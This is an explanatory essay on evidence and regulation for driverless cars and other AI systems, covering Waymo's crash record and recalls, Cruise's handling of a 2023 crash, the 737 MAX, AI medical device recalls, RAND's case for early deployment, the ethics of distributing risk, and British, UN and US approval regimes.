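The largest body of evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, the taxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By its own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 182 instead of 1,023.

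| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 75 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons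 probably favour the human drivers.

The comparison group is everyone who drives on those streets, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. This is the right group for judging whether Waymo's taxis make present traffic safer. Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The cities get little or no snow, and the analysis does not adjust for the time of day.

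An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, supports the general picture. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) uses federal reports for 2021 to 2024, with duplicates removed, and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. They had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could study only Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. It considers the present federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

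These results count against the most pessimistic reading of the heavy tail. On surface streets, any rare faults that remain in Waymo's software cause fewer injuries in total than human error does. But the results do not show how the cars became this safe. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) finds that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, which could be because the company is learning from failures or because it moved into easier areas. Waymo's own comparison mostly pools all software versions, since splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each. The company also assesses each new version against a safety case before release and uses the crash record as a later check on that assessment. Its record is therefore evidence for a combination of both methods.

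The record provides much less evidence about deaths. If Waymo's cars drove 275 million miles without a death, that would show they are no deadlier than human drivers, and they have driven almost that far. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 21 per cent chance of driving that far with at most one death, so a single death makes a large difference to the conclusion. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It includes them in the category of serious injuries, where its cars had about three crashes instead of 58. If deaths fall along with serious injuries, the taxis are saving lives, but there is not yet enough data to confirm that deaths are falling.

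Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in them in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests an advantage over the drivers in those crashes, but the simulations cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that a human would never cause.

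### Faults that came back

Waymo's recalls show more directly what happens after a failure. In these recalls, the company reports a defect to NHTSA and updates the software on its own cars, so nobody has to bring a car to a garage.

A Waymo software update in August 2025 improved how its cars predict what other road users will do, but it led to a recall. The cars were already programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had corrected software by 17 November. The failure caused no collisions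 in those eight weeks, during which the fleet drove about 16 million miles, based on NHTSA's (2025) figure of two million miles a week.

School bus incidents continued after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses but, according to the district, the company refused.

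A case from 12 January 2026 suggests one reason the fix was not enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, but it seems to differ from the one Waymo had corrected. Different causes can put a child in the same danger, and engineers have to find and remove each one separately.

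In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. That alone does not prove the fix useless, since the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since. Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

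Construction zones on freeways have given Waymo more trouble. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) allows a fairly exact chronology:

- On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
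- In June, it recalled 3,871 cars and installed software that recognizes construction zones better and slows down in them. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. A later recall filing, summarized in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, lists eight cars that entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then limited where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*) and also cited a car that had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets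 too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy when it filed the new recall on 19 November.

The freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The 82 per cent reduction applies only to driving on surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

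Two other faults show how much correction times can vary. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that cars approaching standing water on such roads could slow down without stopping, and that the company tightened its weather restrictions the same day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. In another case in May, a car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, then drove on and hit another car. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, about six months later.

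Defenders of learning from experience can fairly say that the company or others noticed most of these faults before anyone was hurt, and that the company could restrict every car within days.

But anyone analysing American roads in advance would list school buses, construction zones, floods and police officers directing traffic as hazards. Engineers apparently had difficulty with the many forms each hazard takes and with side effects of their own changes. A fix for one arrangement of cones left others that the cars could not handle, much as in the example of the thousand faults. In this case, use in service did reveal something that analysis had missed, but seven months after the first incident, repeated corrections had not solved the problem.

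NHTSA now wants to turn such incidents into tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and ways to measure them. A manufacturer could find out before deployment whether its car meets the requirements. The tests would let every company learn from the others' failures, but only in situations that somebody has already encountered and reported.

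### Information that stayed inside

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles that day and tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from the company told them that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees had known this before the meeting. It named poor leadership and an adversarial attitude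 towards regulators among the causes.

The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video from Cruise on 13 October. It suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024, it admitted filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December.

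Cruise's engineers learned the technical lesson, and the recall addressed it. But for up to ten days after the meeting, the regulator had to judge the safety of the remaining cars without the most important fact about the crash. A company demonstrating safety in advance can also leave a bad test result out of its safety case, but such omissions do more damage to the argument for learning from experience, because it depends on strict reporting.

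A European dispute over Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, concerns evidence from before approval as well as from use. The system requires the driver to pay attention at all times. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 and has since promoted its adoption across the European Union. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, Reuters, 2026) reports that RDW will not tell the public how it evaluated the system or why it found it safe. RDW says disclosure would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. According to emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request, Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024.

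Reuters had earlier reported that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on those figures and had done its own extensive testing on closed tracks and public roads, but it did not say how it measured safety. The tests may have been thorough, but without the methods and results, researchers and other regulators cannot check whether the tests covered the conditions in which American drivers have crashed. Nor can they tell later whether experience in Europe contradicts RDW's conclusions. Researchers can scrutinize Waymo's figures more closely because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash it counts.

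### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had no machine-learned component, but it is an example of both a failed advance assessment and a lesson learned too late. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In its safety assessment, the company assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter a false activation. During development, it increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without properly reassessing the hazard. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

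The FAA reacted within days. On 7 November, it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to deal with the fault by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. In December, its specialists estimated that if nobody changed MCAS, the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public a year later at a hearing in the US House of Representatives.

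The second crash came on 10 March 2019, 19 weeks after the first, and killed all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 45 years, the chance of one within 19 weeks would be about 11 per cent. If they were spread over 30 years, it would be 17 per cent. The FAA's estimate implied a still lower risk for those weeks, because fewer than 400 of the thousands of aircraft that Boeing expected to deliver were flying.

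The estimate depended heavily on the FAA specialists' assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the fault correctly. With 90 out of 100, the same calculation would have given about ten times as many crashes. The Lion Air crew had just failed to control the aircraft, though they did not have the new instructions. That accident gave the FAA a reason to doubt Boeing's assumption about pilots, and the FAA replaced it with a similar one.

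Critics of advance assessment can cite the original mistake, but the decision in December was also a judgement about future risk, and it was made after a crash. People can learn what went wrong by investigating a failure, but to decide whether to keep operating while they correct it, they need to estimate how likely the next failure is. The aviation industry, which is unusually good at learning from accidents, identified the dangerous function quickly. Only grounding the fleet at that point would have guaranteed that the lesson came in time to prevent another crash, and regulators did not ground it until after the second one.

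### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide a broader sample than any single company or aircraft. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of these, about 6 per cent, in 182 recalls. The most common reasons were wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

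Most of the recalls were of devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of how well the device works on patients or their data. This suggests that a modest test could have found many of the faults. Even a test on 500 patients, as in the Utah pilot, would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one patient in 100. Failures in service reveal such faults quickly, but a clinical study could have found them before doctors relied on the device.

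The link to validation is only an association. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Their devices may be less thoroughly tested, or more hospitals may use them and report problems. Devices without a recall are not necessarily better. If software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the doctor may also miss it, and when the cancer becomes obvious a year later, it's possible that nobody will trace the mistake to the software.

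## Who bears the risk while a system improves

If a fleet of driverless cars becomes safer by driving, people who share the road with it in the first year face more danger than those who do so in the tenth. A regulator with enough data could measure both risks, but the measurements would not show whether it is right to endanger some people for the benefit of others.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

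The best-known argument for early deployment is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. It compares road deaths in the United States under three policies, which allow driverless cars to be sold once they are 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the comparison. The user chooses how fast traffic grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly driverless cars spread, and how safe they are at first and later. The model then calculates the deaths each year with and without driverless cars, but it does not predict how fast those cars will improve.

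The researchers examined 500 combinations of such assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than human drivers | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

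In this example, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's wider results, in which the 10 per cent policy saved more lives in nearly all combinations over about 15 years and in every combination over about 30 years.

Early release helps in the model partly because people replace their cars slowly, so a 20-year head start puts many more driverless cars on the road by mid-century. It also helps because the cars are assumed to improve faster the more they drive. The head start alone is enough to justify releasing a car that really is 10 per cent safer than a human driver. Only the assumption about learning could justify releasing a car that is still worse than a human driver, and the report does not recommend releasing it.

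All 500 combinations of assumptions depend on someone being able to recognize a car that is 10 per cent safer, so their agreement is limited evidence. Kalra and Paddock earlier calculated that recognizing such a car would take billions of miles of driving. RAND concedes that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety. It also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing driverless vehicles, and states that this had no influence on the work.

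People may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other people, and Kalra thought a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. The report therefore reaches a milder conclusion than its title suggests, that the best threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Waymo has since reported an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes with a fleet of about 3,900 taxis. This suggests that a company can achieve far more than a 10 per cent improvement without selling cars to consumers, at least for injuries on surface streets. But Waymo's system learned much of what it knows on public roads, so its record does not show how much private testing alone would have achieved.

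### A fleet that starts out worse than human drivers

Suppose a driverless fleet takes over miles on which human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year. Its risk starts at 1.2 times that of human drivers, and the ratio falls by 0.2 each year.

| Year | Risk relative to human drivers | Deaths | Difference from human drivers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4,800 | +800 | +800 |
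| 2 | 1.0 | 4,000 | 0 | +800 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3,200 | −800 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2,400 | −1,600 | −1,600 |

The fleet costs 800 lives in the first year, but has saved 1,600 on balance by the end of the fourth.

Whether the early start was worth it depends on what the developer could have done instead. If test tracks and simulation could have produced the same improvement, the developer could have waited two years and released the cars at 0.8. Human drivers would have caused 4,000 deaths in each of the first two years, and the fleet 3,200 and 2,400 in the next two. Waiting would have saved 2,400 lives, 800 more than the early start, so the extra deaths in the first year would have been unnecessary.

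If testing improves nothing, a fleet released in the third year still starts at 1.2. By the end of the fourth year it has caused 800 extra deaths, which is 2,400 more deaths than if it had been released at once. The two policies break even after four years if testing lowers the ratio by 0.15 a year, three quarters of the pace on public roads, but the early fleet would be slightly safer by the fourth year and would save more lives overall after that. So as long as the cars do improve on the road, early deployment leads to more deaths overall only if testing without public exposure could have produced much the same improvement. Nobody knows how close testing comes to matching that improvement for real cars. It probably comes closest for hazards that engineers already know about.

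The fleet may also fail to improve. If it stays at 1.2 for four years, an additional 3,200 people die. If these are the only two possible outcomes, starting early reduces expected deaths only when the chance of success is above two thirds. If the regulator would stop the fleet after two years without progress, failure would lead to 1,600 additional deaths instead, and the threshold falls to one half.

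The starting risk is also uncertain, since a new system has no long record. If the starting ratio were really 2.0 and fell at the same pace, the fleet would need 11 years to make up for the extra deaths in its early years, and it would have to cause no deaths in the last of those 11 years.

Starting with a small fleet greatly reduces the number of extra deaths. Suppose the fleet covers a thousandth of the miles in the first year and grows tenfold each year. On average, it causes less than one extra death in the first year and still saves 1,600 lives in the fourth. This works only if engineers can learn as much from a thousandth of the driving. Otherwise, the cars improve more slowly and the reduction in deaths comes later. But if engineers can learn that much, they don't need a large early fleet, and one of RAND's two reasons for early release is much weaker.

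### Bystanders and consent

The 800 extra people who die in the first year are different people from those the fleet saves in the fourth. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and call it ethically controversial. They also ask how heavily to discount a future benefit that may never come.

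Passengers in a driverless taxi and patients in the Utah pilot have chosen to use the system, but pedestrians have not chosen to share the road with the taxi. *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* lists five factors for judging whether a risk is morally acceptable, starting with informed consent and how voluntary the risk is. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* also treats consent as a primary question. It proposes that developers write an "ethics assurance case" showing how their design and safety decisions follow from openly stated ethical principles.

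But pedestrians have never consented to human drivers either, including newly licensed teenagers. If everyone at risk had to agree, nobody could drive. Defenders of early deployment can add that bystanders benefit too. Over the four years in the example, the fleet kills 14,400 people where human drivers would have killed 16,000, so people who use those roads throughout have on average a 10 per cent lower risk of dying on them. They might reasonably agree to the plan if asked.

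This is a good reply for people who will be around to benefit, but a much weaker one for a tourist who visits in the first year or someone too old to expect many more years. It also assumes that the system will improve and that pedestrians will get their share of the benefit.

The public has accepted airbags even though they kill some people who would otherwise have lived. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites estimates that airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009 but saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. Early airbags endangered certain occupants, such as people sitting out of position, and engineers changed the design to protect them. However, an airbag mainly endangers people inside the car, who are also the ones it protects. As a reason for haste,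 Scanlon and colleagues note that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, about 108 a day.

### When the average falls but some people are worse off

In 2017, a German government ethics commission decided that automated cars should be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The German car industry has since adopted this standard, which it calls "positive risk balance", as its main safety goal. A car that is 10 per cent safer than human drivers would qualify, but the fleet in the example would not until its third year.

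Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. It is hard to calculate fairly, partly because risk depends so much on the road. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A new car's automatic emergency braking can also mask poor automated driving. If the braking prevents more crashes than the automated driving causes, the car is safer than average, even though it would be safer still with automated driving turned off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

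Even a correctly calculated average can hide harm to particular groups. In an example from Noah Goodall, automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants than human drivers do, but 100 more pedestrians. If human drivers kill 4,000 people, of whom 3,200 are occupants and 800 are pedestrians, automated vehicles would kill 2,200 occupants and 900 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 22.5 per cent, while a pedestrian's risk would rise by 12.5 per cent.

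Engineers can cause such a shift unintentionally through the way they program a car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that recent software for planning a car's movements minimizes risk from that car's perspective, which may raise the risk for other road users. For instance, a car might keep further away from an oncoming lorry by passing closer to a cyclist. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that different ways of programming cars for conflicts would systematically change the amount and kind of risk each group of people faces.

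A European Commission report from 2020 recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. In Goodall's example, applying this rule strictly would keep the cars off the road, and a net 900 more people would die each year. That is a lot of deaths to accept for fairness, and the 1,000 occupants who would die also have a claim to protection. The case for the rule is that without it, a company could make its customers safer by putting more risk on people who get nothing from the cars. In practice, developers usually have a third option, such as making the cars drive more slowly near pedestrians, which gives up some of the benefit to protect the people who would otherwise be worse off.

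The public is least likely to accept an average safety record when children are at risk. In one of the school bus violations in Austin, according to Reuters, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off time. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school, with children about. A good average safety record would not settle that question. These incidents also do not show that Waymo's cars endanger children more than human drivers do, because human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and only a comparison of rates could show which is more dangerous.

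### Total harm as the test for certification

P1, an expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues, thought that AI might force certifiers to change how they judge safety. Certifiers now start from a value that society holds, such as safety, set a threshold for it, and check by detailed analysis that the system stays within it. P1 doubted that anyone can determine such thresholds well enough for AI. Certifiers might have to take a more utilitarian view, in which using AI in traffic makes sense if it is expected to reduce injuries and deaths. This is the researchers' paraphrase of one person's speculation, but some rules already lean toward this view. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the United Nations and European Union rules it examines both use human driving as their baseline, and that it remains unclear how to deal with concerns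 beyond net accident statistics.

A certifier who weighs total harm still has to work out how many people the system will kill. Weighing total harm mainly allows an easier target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate that aviation allows for a single type of catastrophic failure.

Those who put rights first object to weighing lives saved against lives lost. The German commission rejected offsetting one person's life against another's in an unavoidable crash, though it admitted that reducing the number of innocent victims might sometimes be justified. Koopman and Widen add that courts do not accept statistics as a defence, and that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers held to the same standard of care as human drivers. Under that standard,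 running a red light and killing somebody would count as negligent driving, however good the fleet's record is.

A utilitarian can answer that people harmed by a delay have rights too, and that nobody hears about them because no single crash can be traced to the delay. This is a strong argument against rules that would keep a much safer car off the road, but it is less persuasive against rules that a developer could satisfy with more work.

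Koopman and Widen accommodate both views. Their first criterion is a positive risk balance, based on a like-for-like comparison. The cars must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, almost never drive negligently, and conform to the industry's safety standards. No particular behaviour may pose an unreasonable risk, even if the overall risk balance is positive. The sixth criterion covers other ethical questions, such as transparency and whether companies blame test drivers for the failings of immature technology.

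### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo also considers both totals and individual cases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) calls choosing between them a "false choice" and describes twelve criteria that the company applies before releasing new software. One compares the predicted collision rate with that of human drivers. Others cover obedience to traffic rules, situations that could cause severe injuries, and behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Analysts check each criterion against a target set beforehand, and a safety board makes the final decision. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide it among cities, which limits how many people are exposed if the prediction is wrong.

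Pedestrians and cyclists have their own criterion, so a good overall average is less likely to obscure harm to them. But the two measures can conflict. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that the board combines them by judgement, since nobody can yet add up all the risks in a single number. The published criteria therefore do not determine whether Waymo would release new software that would save 1,000 occupants but kill 100 more pedestrians.

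The paper also sets no targets. Favarò and colleagues think that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks after discussing more precisely what to measure. Until then, the company that profits from the cars decides how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable, subject to any later action by regulators. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a similar complaint about an earlier industry white paper, whose definitions seem to give developers "an outsized vote" on what is acceptable. P1 and P2 told Fresz and colleagues that technical standards bodies are poorly placed to make that decision instead, because negotiating ethical values is a matter for social and political debate.

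## How regulators divide the work between approval and monitoring

How much a company may decide for itself depends on the country and the product. In Great Britain, the government must authorise a driverless car before it goes on the road. Under US federal law, the manufacturer certifies its own cars and the regulator mostly acts afterwards. Aircraft and medical devices have their own rules. All these regimes differ mainly in what a developer must show before use, what it must report afterwards, who investigates failures, and what happens to the approval when the software changes.

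### Authorisation in Great Britain

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally with nobody watching the road. The car also needs type approval, the usual check that a vehicle model meets technical standards. The authorisation must specify the car's operating domain, meaning the locations and circumstances in which it may drive itself. A company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how the car drives for as long as it is in use.

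The Act defines "safely" only as "to an acceptably safe standard" and leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains a June draft of this statement, sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Ten principles describe how the car should behave, for example by adapting to the weather and following instructions from the emergency services. The car should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. The draft gives no figure for this, so it is unclear whether it would rule out the cars in Goodall's example, which save many occupants but raise the risk to pedestrians by 12.5 per cent.

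The draft has no numerical target for crashes either. The department reasons much as Kalra and Paddock did. British trials are too small to show statistically significant differences in crash rates, and a new car has no crash record for the minister to assess. Officials will therefore judge the car's behaviour before authorisation, using simulation, test tracks and road trials, and judge outcomes later in a yearly public report on the whole self-driving fleet. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology industry's trade association, supports basing the principles on behaviour. The drawback is that a claim such as "the car maintains safe margins" is much harder to disprove than a claim that it detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians.

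Another principle is that if a developer compares its car with human drivers, the data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This may be difficult to apply because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so a developer would have to estimate their crash rate indirectly.

After authorisation, an in-use regulator will check that the cars still drive safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) sets out plans for companies to report collisions and traffic infractions to this regulator. The regulator could fine a company, order it to correct a problem, or restrict its authorisation. Under the Act, a single traffic infraction is sufficient grounds for suspension, and the minister can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while an inquiry is under way.

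Withholding required safety information is a crime. The crime is more serious if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise's handling of its San Francisco crash shows why a regulator might want such a law.

Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find out how to prevent more of them. Under the Act's part on *Policing and investigation*, their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. They are modelled on the British bodies that investigate air, rail and marine accidents. The inspectors may examine a crash to learn from it while the in-use regulator examines the same crash to decide on a sanction. Engineers will probably speak less openly to the inspectors if they expect the regulator to use their answers.

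The government has not yet decided when a software change requires a new authorisation. The department consulted on this from December 2025 to March 2026. If a company retrains its detector every six weeks, a full assessment of each new version would delay corrections, but without any assessment, the authorisation would soon apply to software that no official had examined.

The minister cannot yet authorise any car, because both Houses of Parliament must first approve the safety principles. In October 2026, techUK reported that the department still had to analyse the responses to its draft and would consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year.

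### The UN regulation and its entry into force

The British system will depend partly on a new United Nations regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026. It is numbered 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

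The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and the underlying treaty gives them six months to object. It then takes effect in every member country that has not rejected it or declined to apply it. The Department for Transport expects it to take effect in early 2027.

To get approval, a manufacturer will have to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It will need a structured safety case and a safety management system to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. The approval authority will also examine whether the manufacturer's simulations and tests are credible. The general aim is for the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

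Manufacturers will have to keep monitoring their cars after approval. The draft that the British department described in 2025 had three kinds of report to the approval authority: an initial notification of certain events, a short-term report, and periodic reports. An older UN regulation, No. 156, requires the manufacturer to check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, to go back to the authority before installing it. This check is easier for a new speed limit in the code than for a retrained detector, whose behaviour may have changed in ways the manufacturer has not noticed.

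Countries that apply a regulation under this treaty accept each other's approvals. This avoids much duplicate testing, but people in one country then depend on an assessment made in another, which may be as secret as the Dutch authority's assessment of Tesla's driver-assistance system.

The United States is not a member of this treaty. For non-members, the forum adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which governments can write into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, warns against treating the rules as "the definitive validation" of the technology.

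### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before sale. It can test them later, investigate defects and order recalls. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified its cars this way in June 2022, although they had no steering wheel or pedals. InsideEVs reports that publicly available material about the cars made NHTSA suspicious and that an inspection found several violations of the standards.

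These standards cover things like brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, but none covers how well a computer drives. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard even if no official has assessed its pedestrian detector.

Federal oversight of driving itself begins with crash reports, which companies have had to file for automated vehicles under a standing order since 2021. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main triggers for a report as a death, a serious injury, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment, and a vehicle that has to be towed. These reports made the recalls and independent studies of Waymo possible, but they do not include near misses.

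In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced easier exemptions, new guidance for developers, and a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* counts eight planned rules that would adapt ten existing standards to automated vehicles. But the law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so NHTSA has to turn competent driving into tests that give the same result whoever runs them. This is fairly easy for braking distance but not for a car's behaviour near a road worker with a hand-held stop sign, and the performance standards are probably years away.

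The agency also granted Zoox an exemption from parts of eight standards, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. NHTSA (2026) found that the car was at least as safe overall as one that complied with all of them. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year, on conditions that resemble staged deployment:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not operate in bad weather.
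- Zoox has to tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It reports monthly on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the driving system disengages.
- NHTSA can widen, change or suspend the permission, and can order all the cars to stop if it finds an imminent risk.

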